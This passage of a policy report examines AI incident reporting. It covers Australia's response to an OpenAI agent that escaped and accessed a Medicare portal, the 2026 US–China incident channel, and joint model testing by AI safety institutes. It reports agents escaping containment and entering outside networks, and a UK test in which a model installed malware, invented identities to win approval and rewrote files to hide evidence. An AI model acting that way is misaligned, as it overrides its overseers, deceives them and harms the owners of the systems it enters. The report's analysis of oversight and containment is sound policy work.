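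The published review creates no new duty and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. Some coverage made it sound as if a duty were already in force. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* said the measures oblige companies to report such incidents immediately. The government plans to introduce its legislation in 2027, and until then, Computertrends adds, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose. Head Topics reports that national AI standards due by the end of 2026 would prescribe how companies should notify the government, but the deadline for notification remains unclear.

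Another of the review's recommendations, that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence, could discourage reporting. The offence would apply to a company that did not take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, supports criminal liability because fines barely affect companies this rich. He may be right, but an executive who risked prosecution by reporting an incident would have a reason to keep quiet, especially if the victim had not noticed it. In August, only OpenAI knew about the Medicare access.

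The two recommendations could work together if companies that reported promptly were protected and those that concealed incidents faced heavier penalties. Australia already limits what officials may do with information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents, and the review cites those limits as a model. The protection should cover a first report that later turns out to be wrong, or companies will again wait until they are certain before reporting. It should not cover any carelessness that let the agent escape.

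OpenAI is unlikely to test any of this over the Medicare portal. Head Topics says the agent did not break any current Australian law, but this is not fully settled. The same article reports that the federal police had not investigated, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and Kwon said it would set "clear expectations". California may go further than SB 53. ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026) reports that in November Governor Gavin Newsom proposed placing independent safety monitors inside AI companies and letting state officials intervene if a model seems likely to go rogue. Monitors inside OpenAI might have learned about the Medicare access in August, but they would have needed permission to tell the Australian government.

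Australia could summon an OpenAI executive to Sydney because the company wants to do business there and Australia is on good terms with the United States. A government has much less leverage over a developer that sells nothing in its market. In an incident between the United States and China, a warning would probably have to come from the other government.

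## The US–China AI incident channel of 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, along with a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Each government announced the channel in about a sentence. Neither has publicly defined an incident, named the office that would answer messages, or set a deadline for replies.

### From Beijing to New York

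The first step came during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They shared at least one fear, the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs, as the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) points out.

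Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that he did not think the US and China would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He planned to build "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the safeguards and then spread them around the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

Bessent proposed the incident channel to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. On Sunday 20 September he told reporters about a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". The Chinese side disclosed less. Xinhua's report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the AI discussions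 as part of consultations on the economy and trade.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had already agreed to open a hotline or "incident line", and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Officials may have worked on the agreement earlier. If they had not, it went from proposal to agreement in about a day, which would help explain why it had so few terms.

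A warning channel suited both leaders because it did not restrict either country's AI development. Trump had not wanted much more than that. Before the summit he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

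### Two texts and two names

The White House released a fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry followed on Saturday with a one-page statement that was "light on details", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The table sets the passages on AI side by side, with the American wording from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese wording from The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

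| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The leaders agreed on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
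| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Channel | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments' accounts of the agreement differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports. Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese ministry still used "AI" in its account.

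The difference is harmless as long as officials treat the two terms as synonyms, as the Trump administration does. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any person. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that an ordinary customer-service agent is AI but not superintelligence. The American and Soviet navies had a similar problem in the Black Sea because the English and Russian texts of one sentence in the law of the sea supported different rules. A short definition in English and Chinese would prevent such a dispute, and the governments could agree on one without settling which name to use.

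Bessent gave more detail in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit. He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the published Chinese summary did not list those subjects. Washington hoped to discuss them, but Beijing had not necessarily accepted them.

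Neither government has publicly set a deadline or threshold for alerts more specific than Bessent's words "promptly" and "serious". EconoTimes found nothing on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The announcements give companies no role, although companies would usually know about an incident first. It is unclear whether the dialogue would review past alerts, as the American and Soviet navies reviewed their encounters at sea. The governments may have settled some of these points privately, but companies can't follow a reporting rule they haven't seen, so the governments would eventually have to tell them at least the threshold.

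### What should count as an incident

Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Specialists who spoke to VOA gave different answers. Paul Triolo suggested using the channel when an autonomous agent enters online systems in either country without authorization. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on severe physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI.

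None of them was offering a full definition, but applying their suggestions to particular events shows how easily two reasonable officials could disagree about whether to send a warning.

| Event | Triolo's trigger | Chan's threshold | Sisson's category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An escaped agent copies files from a government website and damages nothing | Met | Probably not met | Accident |
| An escaped agent shuts down a hospital | Met | Met | Accident |
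| A criminal gang uses an AI model to black out a city | Met only if an agent broke in on its own | Met | Deliberate attack |
| A faulty AI-assisted intelligence report almost leads a navy to stop a foreign ship | Not met | Not met, because no harm followed | Unexpected behaviour, though not during research |

The first event resembles OpenAI's entry into the Australian Medicare portal. If Washington applied Chan's threshold and Beijing applied Triolo's, Washington would stay silent about such an intrusion, and Beijing would take the silence as a broken promise.

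Triolo's trigger would make a better first rule because a developer can establish from its own records that an agent entered a system, while the harm may take weeks to measure. But the rule could produce too many notices. OpenAI's search of its old records led it to inform more than 100 organizations, and officials in Beijing would soon stop reading if Washington forwarded every such case. The two governments could limit the rule to government systems and critical infrastructure, then use Chan's idea of serious harm to decide when to alert a senior official. Sisson suggested a further level, in which communication should quickly reach the two leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems or something similarly critical.

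The event in the last row reportedly happened. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* (2026) reports that sources connected to the US military told CNN that the United States nearly moved to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in the spring of 2026 because of an AI error. According to Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يختبر أمن العلاقات الأمريكية الصينية*, which summarizes an analysis in The National Interest, an AI-assisted report had wrongly claimed that the ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces were preparing to act when senior officials discovered the mistake. Al Bayan's article dates the episode to 26 September, so at least one of the dates is wrong.

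If the story is true, an American officer would be unlikely to volunteer it to Beijing, and a rule requiring him to do so would probably fail. But if the interception had gone ahead, a quick admission that the boarding party was acting on a machine's mistake could have mattered a great deal to the Chinese government, more than most notices about stolen files. The channel should permit such a message even if the threshold does not require one.

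### One alert, from California to Chengdu

Suppose an American company is testing an agent on a Saturday night in California. Without anyone intending it, the agent gets out of its test environment, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and locks the staff out of their patient records.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices an incident the morning after it happens. Neither government has published anything about the channel that requires the company to tell Washington. The company could spend three weeks working out what happened, as OpenAI did in August, and the American government would have nothing to send. Triolo's condition that both countries first have domestic reporting systems therefore applies before anyone uses the channel.

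If the company instead calls Washington within the hour, it needs to know whom to call. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but a Treasury secretary will not be on call at all hours for computer intrusions. Triolo thought the job would need dedicated technical staff, who could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. They would also need authority to send a warning without waiting for a cabinet meeting, and a counterpart in Beijing with authority to act on it.

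The duty officer then has to decide whether the case qualifies. The records are locked, but no one yet knows whether any patient has been harmed. Under the 1986 nuclear accident convention, the government of the country that had the accident makes this judgment. The AI channel has no published rule on who decides or how much evidence they need. A sensible rule would let the officer send a warning on suspicion and withdraw it later without penalty.

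The governments have published no form for the message itself. At a minimum, the hospital needs to know when the entry occurred, which network addresses were involved, how to recognize the agent's traffic and whether the agent is still running. The officer has to choose a language and decide whether to name the company, and each decision takes longer if a lawyer has to approve it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 on which languages to use on their hotline.

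Meanwhile, it is Monday morning in Chengdu, where the hospital has noticed a problem and Chinese investigators have traced the connection to a server in the United States. They may want to ask Washington what is happening. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. It is unclear whether the victim's government may also use it to ask questions, or whether the other government must answer.

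Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote about the channel in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November. He worries that the United States or China could mistake a technical failure for an attack because they lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. He called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction", The Straits Times reported. But he thought it unclear how one government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country. He cited Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of what can help.

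LaRoche's argument is convincing, and agreed criteria would only partly solve the problem. A government that had ordered the attack could send the same reassuring message as one that had suffered an accident. Information that the recipient can check would help. If the American officer gives the exact time of entry and the addresses before the Chinese side asks, investigators can compare them with the hospital's logs. If he says that the company will shut the agent down at noon, they can see whether the activity stops then. A hostile state could do all this too, but it would have to abandon the attack, which is most of what Beijing wants at that point.

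No published rule covers what should happen after the message arrives. The American side would presumably have to stop the agent and help restore the records. The Chinese side might promise to hold off any retaliation for a set period, preserve its logs and avoid accusing the United States publicly until its investigators had read the technical details. These promises would not be hard to write down, but it would be harder to persuade Beijing to be more patient with a sender because it had given an alert, since careless companies might then count on that patience.

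Some of the first message will turn out to be wrong, as part of OpenAI's email to Services Australia did. The channel has no published procedure for correcting errors or issuing a final report.

A duty to report incidents involving one's own models would also miss some attacks that use models anyone can download. If a criminal in a third country runs a Chinese open model on his own computers to attack an American hospital, the developer and Beijing may both be unaware of the attack and give no warning. Beijing could at most answer questions about how the model works, so the channel needs a rule for requests for information as well as for warnings.

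### What a warning gives away

A complete warning about the Chengdu agent would give China a good deal of information that Washington might prefer to keep secret. It would show that an American company has an agent capable of breaking into that kind of network, and that the company failed to contain it. It might also reveal how quickly American monitoring detects an escape. If intelligence officers had spotted the agent before the company did, the warning could expose how they found it.

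The most awkward detail to share is the vulnerability in the hospital's defences. Chengdu's technicians urgently need to know how the agent got in, and other Chinese hospitals using the same software need to know too. But American intelligence agencies may value an unrepaired weakness in Chinese networks and object to disclosing it. The safety officer would then want to send the information while the intelligence officer wanted to withhold it, and the intelligence officer could usually win by asking for a delay.

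China would face the same choice if one of its AI agents entered an American system. If an American agent entered a Chinese system, China would have to decide how much to ask Washington, because a detailed question would reveal what Chinese monitors can see and what they missed. Both governments may therefore be slower to use the channel than their experts expect.

Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its durability would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. EconoTimes reported that Chan suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information and warned that distrust could slow even those. His suggestion works well for the dialogue, where officials can choose what to discuss, but less well for an alert, because the company cannot choose which system its agent breaks into.

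Earlier agreements protected secrets by limiting the message to what the recipient needed. The 1988 launch agreement, for instance, lets a government give only a rough launch area for a missile fired from a submarine. The AI equivalent would be a first alert that identifies the affected system and how to block the agent, but omits how the model works and how its developer trained it. Details of the software weakness could follow within a fixed number of days, so that the intelligence officer could not delay them indefinitely.

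Companies also have secrets to protect. Private firms developed more than 90 per cent of the leading AI models in 2025, according to the National Interest analysis. A firm that expects Washington to pass its report to Beijing, and perhaps on to a Chinese competitor, will consult its lawyers before it tells the government. Limiting the first alert would therefore also make firms more willing to report to Washington, provided they knew the limits in advance.

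### Did the November exchange take place?

It is unclear whether the dialogue met separately in November. As of 17 November, the day before leaders began to gather in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, the two governments had not announced a date for the exchange. The Korea Times had interpreted the White House's phrase "by November" as referring to the Trump–Xi meeting there, so the governments may have meant the leaders' conversation itself.

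Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November and continued their talks over an unplanned lunch. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI. Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said that one of the trip's main achievements was an understanding that humans should remain involved in major military decisions. The reported results did not include a threshold, a contact or a starting date for the incident channel.

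Progress on trade was easier to see. The new US–China Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November and planned a working group on agriculture, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two leaders had discussed the board in May, when they also agreed to talk about AI. George Chen of The Asia Group told the newspaper that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chips, and that early results could build trust. This is probably true, but an escaped AI agent would need a much faster response than farm trade issues do.

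### A first step, or a symbol

One can read the September agreement as an outline that officials will fill in later, which would make the lack of detail after two months normal. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management showed an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Chen suggested in September that other countries might follow the precedent. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for cooperation.

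The more sceptical reading is that the leaders wanted something to announce and that competition over AI will keep their officials from making it work. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, was less sceptical. He said dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure, but the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, competition complicates any talks on cooperation because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

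On 16 November, in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in overseas data centres. The rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

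Beijing did not cancel the meeting, and in its account of the meeting it promised more work on AI without mentioning chips. This supports the hopeful reading, because in August 2022 Beijing had suspended military talks over a visit to Taiwan. But Beijing gave up little by showing restraint this time. In November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two governments were setting up, so there may have been no working channel to suspend. Beijing also had other reasons to keep the summit friendly, including its hope of stopping further export controls.

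The chip rule gives Chinese companies a good reason not to report incidents through the channel. Suppose a Chinese company's agent escapes while running on American chips that the company rents in Malaysia. From a full report, Washington would learn where the company got its computing power and could then cut it off. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, Mint reports, and the Treasury secretary also leads on the AI dialogue. A Chinese executive could not expect those officials to disregard what they learned from an alert. To encourage reporting, the two governments could promise not to use alerts to enforce export controls, much as Australia limits what officials may do with information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents.

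Restrictions that protect the American lead could also make Washington more comfortable with the dialogue and Beijing less willing to share anything in it. Chan thought that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more room to approve talks, according to an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, and Bessent had said much the same in May. If Chinese developers caught up, American interest in the talks might fade.

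Bessent's remarks show how hard it will be to keep safety and rivalry apart. On 20 November he said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Washington uses the channel to complain about such attacks, the channel will carry accusations, as the nuclear risk reduction link did in October 2016. Chinese officials might then treat an ordinary question about an intrusion as the start of a complaint.

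Trump's opposition to regulation is less of an obstacle than it may appear, because a duty to warn Beijing would not restrain anyone's research. At APEC he rejected any "globalist" regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, though he also said that governments had to be careful with its bad elements. The difficulty is that Washington would have to make American companies report incidents. Trump's position on such a rule is hard to predict, since Fox News reported that he said both he and Xi wanted regulations.

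The evidence slightly favours seeing the channel as a first step rather than an empty gesture. Rivalry has not stopped the talks. However, the channel commits the governments to far less than the nuclear risk reduction centres did when they began, even though it covers far more. The centres' staff had only a short list of notices to send at first, and the AI channel still lacks a commitment that modest and exact.

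The two governments could begin modestly by naming an office in each capital, exchanging a test message every day and agreeing to report one kind of event, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital network or power grid. This would not require China to accept American chip policy or the United States to slow down any company. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce fails, it will be easier for duty officers to continue a daily test than for their governments to start one.

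## Joint testing by AI safety institutes

Since November 2024, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union have belonged to a network for testing advanced AI. In a joint test, several institutes run agreed tests on the same model, then compare their methods and results in the hope of developing common practices. A norm for testing could range from a common way of scoring answers to an agreement to keep a dangerous model off the market, and rival governments would find some versions much harder to accept than others.

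### Four possible norms

| Norm | What the parties agree | Example | What a government must provide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared method | How to run and score a test | The same questions, settings and scoring rules | Its experts' time |
| Safety conditions | How to contain a dangerous test | No connection to outside networks | Authority over laboratories at home |
| Advance notice | To warn others before a dangerous test | The dates, and whom to call if something gets out | Some disclosure of plans |
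| Action rule | Which result requires a response | A company may not release a model that passes a certain hacking test | Power to stop a company, and proof that it has done so |

A shared method is close to technical exchange because experts can agree on it among themselves and no government has to act on the results. An action rule is close to negotiated governance because it limits what companies may release. Safety conditions and advance notice fit the definition of a CBM better because they leave companies free to build what they like but make it less likely that a test in one country will damage or alarm another.

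Advance notice would be harder to arrange for AI tests than for missile launches. The other side can detect a launch on radar anyway, so announcing it reveals little. Outsiders cannot see a well-contained AI test, so a notice would reveal that a company has a model worth testing for hacking skills. Companies also run tests constantly. Notice would make most sense for the few tests in which a capable agent has some route to outside networks. It could list the network addresses involved so that the other government would recognize stray traffic. A state could also announce a test as cover for a real intrusion, so a government that receives a notice should not be obliged to tolerate an intrusion.

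### Three institutes, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on school maths problems, reading comprehension and questions in fourteen languages. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) acknowledges that some of these tests were probably too easy for the model. The institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn how to test models jointly rather than to assess Llama.

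On the maths problems, the model first scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 96.4 in the American test and 94.8 in the British one. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different methods to extract its final answer. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

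The reading test includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The American institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. This time the scores differed because the American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions, not because anyone had made a mistake. A government that wanted its own model to look harmless could therefore get a low score by writing poor instructions.

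Differences like these would make an action rule hard to apply. If governments had agreed to act on any model that scored above 95 per cent on the maths test, then even after the corrections the American result would have required action and the British result would not. The British result could have been disputed, however, because it had a margin of error of 0.6 points.

### Languages, judges and agents

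The later exercises were larger and used harder material.

| Exercise | Who took part | Models | What they tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading and knowledge in fourteen languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards against harmful requests in ten languages |
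| Results in July 2025 | The same nine | Unnamed models | Agents' handling of fraud and sensitive data in nine languages, and hacking puzzles |
| Results in June 2026 | Singapore and South Korea only | Three agents | Leaks of data during twelve ordinary office and service tasks |

In the second exercise, the institutes gave each model about 700 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards usually worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, but privacy safeguards worked better in some other languages.

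The institutes also had a third AI model judge the answers, to see whether it could replace human reviewers. In Japanese, its judgments differed from the reviewers' 18.9 per cent of the time. It often missed answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. One model, when asked whether someone could run a DNA test on another person's lock of hair, offered practical advice along with legal cautions. The AI judge accepted this because of the cautions, while the human reviewer thought the answer encouraged the test.

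Even a perfectly translated prompt may not test the same thing in every country. Canada's reviewers, working in Cantonese, found a prompt that tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would not have been wrong there. Governments whose laws differ more, for example on political speech, would disagree about far more answers.

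The third exercise tested agents. Its strand on fraud and leaks used about 1,500 tasks and gave the agents some 1,200 tools, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Agents behaved safely in only about 40 per cent of the English tasks. AI judges did worse here too, disagreeing with people in roughly 23 and 28 per cent of cases. One judge classed an instruction to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. People also found some tasks ambiguous, such as a request to send a doctor someone's personal data without removing the name.

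In the hacking strand, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two models two sets of puzzles. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of puzzles affected the results more than anything else the testers varied. With the standard instructions, one model solved about two-thirds of one set and a tenth of the other. Removing one of its tools or rewording its instructions made little difference. An action rule based on "hacking ability" would therefore have to name the exact puzzles and replace them once developers had trained their models on them.

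The write-up also needed checking. Seah and colleagues say that model E did worse when the testers made its output more random, while model F was largely unaffected. UK AISI's summary of the same exercise reverses the two. The slip is harmless in a methods exercise but could be serious if a government were deciding which model to restrict.

### A new name and a first common text

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Trump administration had already dropped "safety" from the American institute's name when it turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as FedScoop's *NIST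 AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* recounts. The center hosted the San Diego meeting but is not listed as a participant in the 2025 exercises, although the hacking strand used its version of one set of puzzles. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), says it will use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

The members are still Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and no Chinese institute is listed in any of the exercises. The network has tested models in Mandarin, but Singapore and Australia ran those tests.

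In 2026 the network concentrated on writing guidance. It completed its first common text, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for a July meeting in Seoul. The document explains how to choose a test, get a model to perform at its best, record the settings and check an automatic grader against human judgment. Most of this guidance responds to problems the institutes had in their exercises.

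The text sets a norm for method only. It leaves out the interpretation of results, although the 2024 pilot was supposed to prepare for cooperation on that too. It also excludes tests of agents, including the design of the sandbox (the sealed environment in which an agent runs), and refers readers to other organizations' documents on these subjects. It is intended for independent evaluators, and its stated purpose is to help businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. After Seoul, the members planned further guidance with particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

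Singapore and South Korea had meanwhile run a bilateral test of AI agents. Each country built its own environment for the same twelve tasks, such as welcoming new employees or handling refunds, to see whether the differences would change the findings. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that none of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. They note that an agent that fails before it reaches the sensitive data can look safer than one that completes the task, because it leaks nothing. They therefore recorded how often an agent never got far enough for the risk to arise.

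### Keeping a dangerous test contained

The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents showed why other countries have an interest in how a laboratory runs its tests. People outside OpenAI had no say in its precautions and no warning that they might be affected.

Government institutes take similar risks. Britain's AI Security Institute removes many of a model's usual restrictions before testing it, to learn what it could do if someone misused it. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that in one such test Anthropic's Mythos model, without being told to, tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

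If a government institute's AI agent escaped and entered a rival country's network, investigators there would trace the intrusion to a foreign government agency. They would be less likely to believe it was an accident than if the agent had come from a company. Institutes therefore have their own reason to want common safety conditions and to be able to show that they follow them.

The joint exercises already used some of these precautions. In 2025 the institutes wrote tools that only simulated sending money or email, so an agent that misbehaved could do no harm outside the test. Singapore and South Korea ran most of their services on local machines without internet access. They made an exception for the messaging service Slack, which was difficult to copy, and connected the agents to a real workspace where people could see what they posted. That was reasonable for testing an office assistant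 but would be a poor choice for testing a hacking agent, so a common rule would have to set stricter conditions for more dangerous tests.

In an open letter on 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for developers to keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also want an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. That is doubtful for tests of unreleased models, which the act largely exempts.

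No governments appear to have agreed on containment conditions with each other, and the scientists' call for a new body to set them suggests that no existing body does. A British–Australian memorandum of May 2026 covers shared research, good practice in evaluation and possible staff exchanges, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* lists its priorities as compatible security standards, more information sharing, and closer technical work that may include coordinated evaluations. The announcement doesn't mention containment, though it could become part of those standards. Individual developers have tightened their own precautions, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach.

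Strict containment can also make an agent look less capable than it is. An automated review of transcripts from the 2025 hacking exercise found that agents had run into missing internet access in almost all of about 40 hard tasks, and in very few of the easy ones. Some of those tasks may have been hard for other reasons, but an agent that can't download a program it wants may fail at something it could do in the real world. An institute that seals its sandbox would then report a lower score than one that leaves a connection open, and the careless institute would appear more thorough. Governments that agree on a method should agree on safety conditions at the same time, so that nobody gets a better measurement by taking a bigger risk. For tasks that need the web, testers could give the agent a stored copy of the relevant pages.

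A rival government could not easily check whether a laboratory had disconnected its computers, and independent overseers would help only if both governments trusted them. Even so, a published standard would help the victim of an escape. If one had existed, Australia could have asked OpenAI which rule it had broken, instead of first working out what the rule should have been.

### Sharing tests with a rival

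Governments have reason to worry that joint tests would expose what their best models can do. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic had also given no one outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. By October the British institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

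If Washington hesitates to show a new model to London, it will not give one to Beijing, but rivals could still share a testing method without sharing a model. Each could run the same test at home, which would be enough for the exchange of testing practices that Bessent hopes for. The network's Canadian member recommends being open about methods while practicing "selective disclosure", under which evaluators withhold dangerous biological or cyber test material and successful ways around a model's safeguards. Joint red teaming, which the 2023 workshop discussed, would be much harder to limit in this way because its purpose is to find ways around those safeguards.

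When each side tests its own models at home, it depends on the other to test honestly and thoroughly. Both could partly address this by first testing a model that anyone can download, as the network did in 2024. If the model scored 73 on a reading test run by Chinese testers and 83 on the same test run by American testers, both sides would know that their methods differed before either reported on its own models. This would reveal unintentional differences in method, the only kind the network found, but a government could still test its own models less thoroughly than the public one.

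Another objection is that comparable scores would feed competition. Each government would learn from a reliable ranking of models by hacking skill how far ahead or behind it was, and the one behind might speed up. The network has reduced this problem by hiding which model got which result and by treating scores as secondary to methods. But its 2026 guidance deals largely with capability tests and lists comparing models as one reason to run them. Rivals would be wiser to start by comparing how well their sandboxes contain models. A government that learns its rival's containment is better has a reason to improve its own, and that improvement gives neither side a weapon.

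The most damaging objection to the network as it stands is that like-minded states are not the ones that need reassurance. Most of its members are American allies or close partners. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, spoke of working on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Cooperation among allies does not make the United States or China less likely to misread the other's tests.

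In the network's defence, friendly countries are also at risk from each other's tests, as Australia discovered, and they are better placed than rivals to work out the basic methods. The three teams of 2024 found their scoring problem by exchanging code and complete transcripts, which rivals would be slow to do. Others can now avoid the problem without repeating the exchange. The institutes have also put many of their test questions and tools online, so a Chinese laboratory could use them without joining the network.

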